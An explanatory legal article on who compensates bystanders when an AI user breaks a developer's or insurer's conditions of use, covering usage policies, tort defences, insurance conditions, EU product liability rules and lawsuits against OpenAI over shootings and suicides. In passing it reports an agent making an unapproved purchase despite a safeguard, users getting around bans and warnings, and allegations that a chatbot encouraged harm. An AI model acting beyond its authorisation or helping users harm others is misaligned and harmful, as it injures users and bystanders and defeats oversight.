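# Compensating bystanders when an AI user breaks the conditions of use

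## How can a bystander be left without compensation when an AI user breaks the rules?

Companies that supply AI systems set conditions on who may use them, for what purposes and with which safeguards. If a bystander is hurt because a user broke these conditions, the bystander often has a good legal claim against somebody but may still not be paid. The company that made the system may blame the user, the user's insurer may refuse the claim because the user broke the rules, and the user may have no money. Legislators faced much the same problem with road accidents in the twentieth century, and they responded with compulsory insurance and funds to compensate people hurt by uninsured drivers. Comparable arrangements for AI are so far mostly proposals.

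The developer makes and supplies the AI system. The user, a person or a firm, runs it; EU law calls a professional user a "deployer". The insurer has sold the user a policy against claims by other people. The bystander, or "third party" in legal language, is someone harmed by the system who never agreed to any of its terms. The deployment conditions are the rules on which the developer supplies the system, plus any that the insurer adds.

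The problem is most serious with AI agents, which *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes as systems that can achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision. The paper collects five incidents involving increasingly autonomous systems. In one, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's built-in safeguard against unapproved purchases. All five incidents involved people dealing with the system or the business behind it. A bystander has no such dealings and so has no chance beforehand to read the terms, choose another product or complain to customer service.

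### Where the conditions come from

Large developers publish usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, has rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval, including "doors, gates, conveyors" and other machinery that could strike or crush a person nearby. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and "stop it at any time". The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and limits on speed or force must be built into the equipment or a separate controller that works independently of the model. These rules don't apply if a qualified person reviews each command before the equipment carries it out.

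OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) more broadly ban "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers steps that materially affect a person's safety, and its listed areas include critical infrastructure and "product safety components". OpenAI also forbids "circumventing our safeguards". The nearest rule in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) concerns automated decisions that damage individual rights in fields such as employment and healthcare, so it is a poor fit for machinery.

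Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, under conditions set out in a licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits several activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including "Operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". It also prohibits deliberately removing safety measures. Under NVIDIA (2025), a user who disabled a safety guardrail without a substantially similar replacement automatically lost the right to use the model.

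Some of these licence conditions are disappearing. NVIDIA (2026) left the guardrail clause out of the licence it released in April, and in May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would adopt a permissive licence for future releases of four model families. Meta released its August model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what the model is used for (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A user of such a model may have no condition from the developer to break. Any requirement for human approval would then come from the instructions of the finished product's maker or from the user's insurance policy.

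The same conduct, posing the same danger to a bystander, can break one set of conditions and satisfy another. Suppose a firm lets an agent operate a gate without anyone approving its commands, but has a trained attendant at a stop button and a force limiter in the motor. The firm would meet Anthropic's requirements for physical actions. It might well break OpenAI's ban, depending on whether watching counts as review. Under the Llama 4 policy, compliance could depend on whether a gate is heavy machinery.

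### Why the conditions do not bind the bystander

A contract binds the people who agree to it. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products. The Llama 4 licence, published on Meta's download page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses or distributes the model. NVIDIA's 2025 agreement is between NVIDIA and "You". A bystander has done none of these things and has probably never heard of the software, so a developer cannot claim that the bystander accepted the risk. Nor can Meta hold the bystander to the clause excluding its liability for indirect losses, since that clause operates between Meta and the licensee.

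The Llama 4 licence requires the user to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) for "any claim by any third party" that arises from the user's use of the model, and both NVIDIA licences contain the same promise. This promise would have little purpose if third parties could not sue. But the user makes it to the developer, so it gives the bystander nothing, and its value to the developer depends on the user's assets.

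The bystander normally cannot enforce the conditions either. The developer enforces them, through sanctions that mainly concern the user's access and do not compensate an injured person. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, suspend or terminate the account, and OpenAI likewise threatens loss of access and unspecified "other penalties".

The bystander is not a party to the insurance policy, so its conditions cannot bind her. But she can still be left without compensation if the AI user breaks them, because they may determine whether the insurer's money reaches her.

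### An invented example: the gate case

In a hypothetical case, a small firm runs an AI agent that opens and closes a building's gates. The agent's licence and the firm's liability insurance policy both require a human to approve each command. Approving every delivery van is tedious, so the firm switches approval off. Some weeks later, the agent closes a gate on a passer-by. Her losses, including medical care and missed earnings, come to £400,000, but the firm has only £50,000.

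### Liability, insurance and funds

Tort is the branch of law under which a person who wrongfully harms another must pay for the harm, whether or not the two have a contract. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe the forms of it that matter most for AI in the United States. Three of them bear on the gate:

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury.
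- Products liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries that a defective product causes in foreseeable use. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information, and the injured person need not prove that the seller was careless.
- Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work.

The passer-by's most obvious claim is in negligence against the firm, which removed a check meant to prevent this kind of accident. If an employee flipped the switch, the firm is liable for the employee's act. The firm's breach of the conditions of use does not weaken her claim and may help to prove it. She may also have a products liability claim against the developer if the agent was defective. Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system was not good enough for its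 task, and on users when they misuse a system. They add that a user who knows, or should know, a system's limits can be liable for deploying it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The gate case has elements of both inadequacy and misuse, since the agent closed the gate at the wrong moment and the firm had removed the person who might have stopped it.

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes other people, up to a limit. An exclusion removes a kind of loss or use from the cover. For example, when a US insurer adds standard form CG 40 47 to a general liability policy, the policy does not cover bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI (the form is reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements*, 2025). In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a coverage lawyer says she has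 seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use this form and two related ones. The number of policies that now carry the exclusion could be much smaller than these filings suggest.

A policy condition makes cover depend on what the policyholder does or refrains from doing. An exclusion like CG 40 47, by contrast, applies however careful the firm was, so the passer-by would face a refusal even if a human had approved the fatal command. WTW's *Insuring the AI Age* (2025), a broker's guide, reports that some insurers will cover fully autonomous AI, but often at lower limits or "with strict conditions". Underwriters interviewed for Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* look for a person who can override the model when it begins to drift from its purpose. The gate firm's condition that a person approve every command is a strict version of the same idea.

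Lawmakers have several ways to make the bystander less dependent on the user's wealth and good behaviour. They can make liability insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars. They can give the victim direct action, which is a right to claim from the wrongdoer's insurer without first collecting from the wrongdoer. They can set up a guarantee fund, usually at insurers' expense, to pay victims whose wrongdoer is uninsured or unidentified, as motor insurers' bureaus do for road accidents. They can also set up a no-fault fund, which pays for a defined kind of injury without proof that anyone was liable. Haykel calls this approach the "net" and tort liability the "stick".

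Whoever pays the victim under such a scheme may have recourse, the right to recover the money from the person responsible. If the gate firm's insurer had to pay the passer-by £400,000 and then sought to recover it from the firm, it would collect £50,000 at most. With recourse, the wrongdoer still owes the money, but the insurer or the fund, rather than the victim, bears the risk that the wrongdoer can't pay.

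### The four points of failure

Without a scheme of that kind, the passer-by can look to the developer, the firm's insurer and the firm itself.

The developer may not be liable. It can argue that the agent was safe as supplied, with approval switched on, and that the firm made it dangerous. OpenAI has used users' breaches of its terms as a defence in lawsuits. Haykel notes that US law has typically treated standalone software as a service, so the rules on defective products may not cover the agent. Haykel also reports that, until a jury found against Tesla in August 2025, the makers escaped all liability in most cases over automated-driving crashes involving Uber and Tesla.

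The insurer may refuse to pay. In the gate case it could cite the broken condition, though whether the law lets it do so against an injured stranger depends on the kind of insurance and the country. An exclusion in the policy would give it another reason. Older policies may contain neither, but Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that liability wording written with a human decision-maker in mind may not clearly cover a loss that a system causes when no human is directing it. Even if the insurer pays, a low limit on the cover can leave the bystander only partly compensated.

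The user may be judgment-proof, which is the legal term for someone too poor to pay the damages a court would award. If the passer-by wins against the firm and takes everything it has, she recovers £50,000 of her £400,000 loss. Legal costs and the firm's other creditors would reduce that amount. Weil and colleagues give the example of terrorists whose assets the courts cannot reach, but an ordinary small business with little money in the bank can also be judgment-proof.

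Finally, nobody may be able to identify the user. The bystander then cannot sue the user for negligence or learn which insurer, if any, covered them. If investigators also cannot tell which AI system sent the command, the bystander cannot bring a claim against the developer either.

The passer-by is fully compensated if just one party with enough money has to pay. If a court holds the developer liable for the full loss, she receives £400,000, and the developer can recover no more than £50,000 from the firm under an indemnity. If the insurer has to pay instead, it too can recover no more than £50,000 from the firm. Under any rule, the developer, the insurer, a fund or the passer-by must bear the remaining £350,000, because the firm cannot.

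### Two variants of the gate case

In the first variant, the user running the agent switches approval off and has the gate close on someone he intends to injure. Weil and colleagues distinguish an instruction the user gives in order to cause harm, which is an intentional tort, from one that merely creates an unreasonable risk, which is negligence. Intent strengthens the bystander's claim against the user but makes compensation harder to collect, because insurers commonly decline to cover deliberate harm and the developer can argue more strongly that the user alone caused the injury.

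In the second variant, the passer-by never learns who the user was. Someone opens an account under false details, and their agent sends the closing command over the internet. The owner of the building has done nothing wrong. The passer-by would be equally unable to identify a user who had stolen access to someone else's account. Ropes & Gray describe "LLMjacking", in which outsiders take over and exploit an organisation's credentials for a language model. Investigators who trace the account then find that organisation rather than the user. The developer's records may be the passer-by's only way to identify the user.

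## Does the user's breach protect the developer from the bystander's claim?

A user's breach of the deployment conditions does not by itself defeat a bystander's claim against the developer. But the developer can use the breach to argue that the user misused the product, that the user's act was the real cause of the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that it had no duty to control the user. Courts have dealt with these arguments for decades in cases about machines, cars and psychiatric patients. The arguments tend to fail when the defendant should have expected that kind of behavior. No court appears to have decided yet how they apply to a bystander's claim against the developer of a general-purpose AI system.

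### Why terms of use do not waive a stranger's rights

Because the terms do not bind a bystander, a user who accepts them cannot waive her claim.

Until the early twentieth century, a manufacturer could often defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it had no contract with the injured person. New York's highest court rejected that argument in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a case about a collapsed car wheel, and courts elsewhere followed.

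The California Supreme Court went further in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft went out of control and hit another car. The court let the people in the other car rely on strict liability, so they did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. It reasoned that bystanders need, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

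The terms are still evidence of how the developer meant the system to be used and what it told the user about the dangers. Both points come up in the defences below.

### Misuse and removed safeguards

A manufacturer must make its product reasonably safe for the uses it can foresee, which can include uses it has forbidden. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the manufacturer to prove that the misuse or modification was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

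A written prohibition can even weaken this defence. Meta's Llama 4 policy bans using the model to operate heavy machinery, which is fair evidence that Meta expected some users to try this. The developer's better argument is that the ban was a warning, and that a manufacturer may assume users will follow a clear warning. American courts accept this argument up to a point, but many also hold that a warning cannot replace a reasonably available safer design. A warning to the user also does not help a bystander avoid the danger.

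California has two tests for a defective design, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, given the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. For an AI agent, the alternative might be a version that moves machinery only after a person approves the command.

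The closest older parallel to an AI user who switches off human approval is a series of New York cases about removed safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety guard of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen that a customer would do this. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, the court allowed the injured worker's claim to continue because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder with a missing guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a safeguard, even where *Robinson* protects it from liability for the design.

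So it matters a good deal how the AI user got around the safeguard. If the developer supplied an "off" setting, the bystander can compare the system to the forklift. If the user had to break into the software, the developer can rely on *Robinson*, at least in New York.

All of this assumes that an AI system is a product. In a suit over a 14-year-old user's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as one, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge also found that the boy's mother had adequately alleged a duty of care. The ruling let the claims go ahead but did not find the app defective. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative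 AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

### Whether the user's act breaks the chain of causation

The developer may accept that its system played some part in the injury but argue that the user's later act was a "superseding cause", which replaces the developer's conduct as the legal cause. Courts usually reject this argument when the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A firm that leaves a loaded crane unlocked beside a school can't escape liability by arguing that a child climbed in.

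In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered money to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers were chasing him when one forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The teenager had broken traffic law and the station had told nobody to speed, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its contest. The court also rejected a free-speech defence.

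The claim is harder to win if the user committed a deliberate crime. Courts are more willing to find that a murderer alone caused a death, unless the defendant had a particular reason to guard against that crime. The claimant must also prove factual causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the developer's failure. If the user had already decided to attack and could have found the same help elsewhere, the developer may win on factual causation even if its safeguards were poor.

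Foreseeability matters in both product and negligence claims, but the parties may mean different things by it. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will use its system to hurt people, but it may have no way to foresee that a particular user will do so on a particular day. General foreseeability is often enough for a claim about bad design. A claim that the developer should have called the police usually requires the more specific kind, so bystanders' lawyers rely heavily on internal alerts and banned accounts.

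Even when the user's breach does not defeat the bystander's claim, it may reduce the amount the developer owes. In California, a defendant that shares responsibility with others may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own percentage of compensation for pain and suffering. In Florida, a negligent defendant generally pays only its own percentage of all damages, so if the user cannot pay a judgment, the bystander bears the user's percentage.

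### Whether the developer had to control the user

American tort law generally imposes no duty to control another adult's conduct or to warn that adult's potential victims, but it makes an exception for certain special relationships. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

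A developer will deny that it resembles a therapist, since it has a huge number of users, no clinical training and limited knowledge of who they are. Bystanders can respond that a company which reads flagged conversations and bans accounts already has the knowledge and control that justify a duty. Or they can avoid the comparison by suing over what the AI system itself did, because everyone has a duty not to create unreasonable risks through their own conduct, including by making someone else's wrongdoing more likely. The second argument seems stronger where the system gave substantive help, but it raises the questions of defect and causation again.

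### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

OpenAI explicitly relied on a user's breach in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, died by suicide. His parents sued, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI claimed that the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. The company said Raine had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage, and that the terms also prohibited using it for suicide or self-harm. It added that he had shown serious risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI also said the chatbot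 had directed him to support resources more than 100 times and he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", which is an argument that the misuse was foreseeable. If a warning was easy to get around and the company knew that distressed teenagers used the product, it is hard to call what happened extraordinary. When Mondaq's article appeared, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

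*Raine* is only a partial guide for bystanders' claims, because the person harmed was the user. He had dealings with OpenAI, and a court can in principle reduce a claim because of the injured person's own conduct. A developer has no such argument against a bystander who did nothing wrong.

### Suits by bystanders

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits over harm to ChatGPT users or the people around them. Three sets of suits concern bystanders who were killed or wounded.

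**Tumbler Ridge.** On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, wounded 27 others, and then killed herself. Families and victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has also sued.

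Both sides agree that OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and that she got around the ban by opening a second one. Most of the rest is disputed. The September complaints, as described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), allege that an automated system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly for the failure to alert the police, but an apology is not an admission that the company had a legal duty to do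 so.

The claimants accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, so they are using both routes around the general no-duty rule. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about a patient who threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also counts over 1,800 occasions on which ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests, and over 500 on which it suggested professional help. According to the company, she cut her use by over 90 percent after complaining about newer versions of the chatbot. If those figures are right, they help OpenAI on both care and causation, but they don't settle either issue, because a few harmful answers could matter more than many refusals.

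The shooter's second account clearly breached the conditions on who may use ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that its ban was a reasonable precaution that she evaded, while the claimants can cite the ban and the second account as proof that the company knew she was dangerous and that the ban was easy to evade. The breach probably helps the claimants more on foreseeability.

OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its motion also says that much of the evidence on causation is there, where a California court cannot compel it (summarised in MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). If OpenAI wins, the bystanders would have to start again in another court,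 under procedures that may suit them less, but their claims would survive.

In the latest reported ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

**Florida State University.** A gunman attacked the university's campus in April 2025. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The free-speech issue from *Weirum* has also come up. A widow who says ChatGPT helped to plan the attack has told the court that OpenAI can't rely on the First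 Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In another suit, a wounded student is seeking punitive damages as well as compensation, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Nothing in these filings suggests that OpenAI had flagged the gunman before the attack, so the argument that it should have alerted someone looks weaker than in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

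Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court in December 2025. The bank claims that ChatGPT drove a mentally unstable man to violence, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit over his death.

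Both suits rest on the same conversations. In the estate's suit, Soelberg, the user, is the person harmed, so OpenAI can use his own conduct as a defense. In the bank's suit, he is a third party, and OpenAI would have to show that his crime broke the chain of causation or that it owed his mother no duty. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits include strict liability and negligence claims. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it.

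On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the bank's case with 11 others, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and the bank opposed it. The judge paused all 12 suits, including any further challenge to the claimants' pleadings, pending the assignment of a trial judge. He did not consider in this order whether a user's misuse is a defence.

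A court may also help a bystander before anyone is injured. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend and obtained an order that kept his account blocked and gave her lawyers his chat logs. Such logs could be as useful as the block to a bystander who needs to prove what a developer knew.

### The European rules on defective products

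EU law answers several of these questions more directly. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault when a defective product injures a person. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Four other provisions matter most when a user has broken the rules:

- Article 7 requires courts to consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.
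- Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it.
- Article 14 lets a manufacturer that has paid the victim pursue others who are liable for the same damage.
- Article 15 prohibits the use of a contract to limit or exclude liability towards the injured person.

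If the AI system was defective and the user was careless, the bystander can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which then bears the risk that the user can't reimburse it. But the bystander must still show that a defect caused the injury. Article 13 does not help the bystander if the system was safe enough for every foreseeable use and only an outlandish act by the user made it dangerous.

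Article 10 makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence after a court order. Manufacturers still have some defences under Article 11. For example, they can show that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market, but not if the defect is in software or updates that remain within their control.

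Article 8 treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as a manufacturer. A firm that retrained a downloaded model to remove its safety limits might fall under this rule. Changing an ordinary setting probably would not be enough. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Article 8 permits national compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone.

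EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If a country misses the deadline, a bystander there can't sue a developer by relying on the directive alone, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which already had similar rules on foreseeable use, third parties and contracts but did not expressly mention software.

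The EU's AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but it can help them show what a developer should have foreseen. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of such misuse, and Article 14 requires designs that allow effective human oversight. Under Article 26, professional users must take appropriate measures to follow the instructions and must assign oversight to competent people.

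The Act therefore treats it as normal that some users will ignore instructions, and puts duties on both providers and users. If a provider never considered that users might disable an approval step, a bystander could argue that this failure breached a mandatory safety requirement and ask for the presumption of defect. She cannot make this argument yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

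### Proposals for strict liability to non-users

Some American reformers want developers to pay bystanders even when nobody can identify a defect. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers of certain AI models strictly liable for injuries to non-users. Broadly, it covered cases where the model did something that would be a tort or crime if a person had done it, and that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen. The bill did not become law in that year's session.

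Gabriel Weil, a law professor and lead author of *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, argued for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. That is difficult when even experts do not know how to make a system reliably safe, and a developer that followed accepted practice could lawfully impose large risks on outsiders. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm whatever precautions it took, so it has reason to look for better ones or delay a risky release. Non-users lack the partial protection that users can get through prices and contracts.

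Steven Shavell's economic analysis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) supports part of this by showing that strict liability makes injurers consider how much they engage in a risky activity, as well as how carefully. The main weakness of strict liability is that victims may take less care if they know they will be compensated. This is a minor concern with bystanders, who can do little to avoid an AI system's mistakes.

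Making the developer pay raises three serious objections. A developer does not capture all the benefits of a useful model, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage worthwhile products. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot supervise the model or switch it off. And where the user could have prevented the accident most easily, by leaving a safeguard on, making the developer pay may give the wrong party the incentive to prevent accidents. Letting the developer recover the money from the user only partly answers this last objection, because many users could not pay a judgment against them.

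The Rhode Island bill responds by excluding harm that the user intended or should have foreseen. This is easy to defend in terms of blame, since the victim can then sue the user as a wrongdoer. But it helps the bystander least when the developer's argument for blaming the user is strongest, even if the user is judgment-proof. Whether someone else should pay for deliberate injuries is a separate question that also arises for insurers and compensation funds.

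### The gate case

In the gate case, the developer's best defence to the passer-by's claim would be misuse. Whether it succeeded would depend on how the firm switched off human approval.

If the agent came with a setting that let it run machinery unsupervised, the bystander's claim against the developer looks fairly strong, because people will predictably tire of approving every delivery van and the developer could have locked the setting for equipment that can crush someone. The developer might reply that unattended operation is useful in fenced-off areas, and that the firm chose to use it beside a pavement. If the firm's staff had rewritten the software to defeat a locked control, her claim against the developer would be much weaker. She would also need to show that either the agent's decision to close the gate or the missing lock on the setting was a defect.

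What the developer knew could change the result. If it hosted the agent on its own servers, it may have had weeks of records showing that nobody was approving commands. Those records would make it hard to call the accident unforeseeable and would strengthen an argument that the developer should have intervened. If the firm had downloaded the model instead, the developer would probably have had no such records.

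In an EU country that has adopted the new directive, the developer of a defective agent would owe the passer-by her full £400,000, however badly the firm behaved. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also bars a producer from limiting its liability by contract and takes expected use into account. But it applies to "goods" and may not cover software supplied on its own. Under the Rhode Island bill, she might get nothing from the developer, because a firm that disables a safety check can reasonably foresee an accident.

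In the United States, the result could depend on how the state divides the loss. Suppose a jury assigns 75 percent of the responsibility to the firm and 25 percent to the developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the developer pays £100,000 and the firm pays the £50,000 it has, leaving the passer-by £250,000 short. If the developer must cover all her economic losses, she receives the full £400,000. The developer can then claim £300,000 from the firm, but will collect no more than £50,000.

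## Can the user's insurer refuse to pay because a condition was broken?

The insurer can usually refuse to pay because of a broken condition if the insurance is voluntary. An injured person who claims on a wrongdoer's liability policy generally has the same rights against the insurer as the wrongdoer had, so a defence that would have defeated the policyholder's claim also defeats hers, even though she never saw the policy. Legislators have changed this rule for some compulsory insurance, notably car insurance, but most firms that run AI agents buy liability cover by choice.

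An insurer cannot refuse to pay solely because a firm broke the AI developer's terms of use. The breach must also matter under the firm's insurance policy. For example, if the policy requires the firm to follow its suppliers' instructions, breaking the developer's terms also breaches the policy.

### How the victim acquires the insured's rights

English law at first gave an injured person no claim on the wrongdoer's liability policy. In *Re Harrington Motor Co* (1928), the Court of Appeal held that an insolvent company's insurance money was part of its general assets, so the man the company had injured had to share the money with its other creditors. Parliament reversed that result with a 1930 Act, and the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 is the modern version of that Act.

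When an insured firm goes into liquidation, administration or certain arrangements with its creditors, section 1 transfers its rights under the policy to the person it injured. She can sue the insurer without suing the firm first, but she must still prove that the firm was liable to her and for how much. The insurer can use any defence the firm would have had, such as that it took reasonable care. The insurer can also dispute the cover, because the rights she acquires are still subject to the policy's conditions. If the firm stays solvent, the Act gives her no claim against the insurer, so she has to sue the firm and rely on it to claim on its policy.

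The Act removes some obstacles. Under section 9, the victim can fulfil a condition in the firm's place, for example by notifying the insurer of the accident herself. In injury cases, the insurer cannot insist that the firm pay her before claiming on the policy, which an insolvent firm could not do. If the firm no longer exists, the insurer cannot refuse to pay because the firm failed to provide information or assistance, although a duty to notify the insurer of the claim still applies. Section 10, however, lets the insurer deduct money the firm owed it under the policy, such as unpaid premiums. Section 9 does not help if the firm broke a safety condition, because the victim cannot go back and supervise an AI agent on the firm's behalf.

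Other legal systems have similar rules. In California, a person who has won a judgment for bodily injury can sue the wrongdoer's insurer "on the policy and subject to its terms and limitations".

### Late notice

A victim can lose a claim against the insurer because of the policyholder's mistake after the accident. Door staff threw Daniel Makin out of a bar in August 2017, and two days later he had a stroke that left him seriously disabled, according to HFW's *Court revisits notification claims conditions and Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act*. He claimed under the 2010 Act against QBE, which insured the door staff's employer, a security company. The policy listed what the company had to do after an incident and stated that a breach "will entitle us to refuse to deal with the relevant claim", as quoted in Lloyd's Insurance Law Reporter's *Makin v Protec Security Group Ltd*.

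In *Daniel Makin v The Restaurant Muse Limited & Ors* (2025), the High Court treated these requirements as conditions precedent, which a policyholder must meet before the insurer owes anything. The security company had not met the notification requirements, so QBE could refuse to pay Makin just as it could have refused the company. In *Archer v R 'N' F Catering*, a claimant against a restaurant's insurer lost for the same reason. Swain's *Insureds' breaches of conditions precedent preclude third parties recovering from insurers* discusses both cases.

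The victim's right to give notice herself helps only if she finds the insurer in time. Most American states are more lenient about late notice and require an insurer to show that the delay harmed its position, at least under policies that cover accidents during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives.

### Broken rules about how the firm operates

A case about mouldy meat more closely resembles that of a firm that ignores its AI conditions. D&S Storage kept meat for a producer, Scotbeef. D&S's insurer, Lonham, required D&S to trade on standard industry terms, which would have limited its liability, but D&S failed to make them part of its contract with Scotbeef. After D&S went into liquidation, Scotbeef pursued Lonham for £395,588, a figure reported by DAC Beachcroft. The Court of Appeal held that D&S had breached warranties in the policy and that Lonham therefore owed Scotbeef nothing,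 according to Simmons & Simmons' *Representations and warranties under the Insurance Act 2015* (2025).

Scotbeef, unlike a passer-by, could at least have checked its own contract with D&S.

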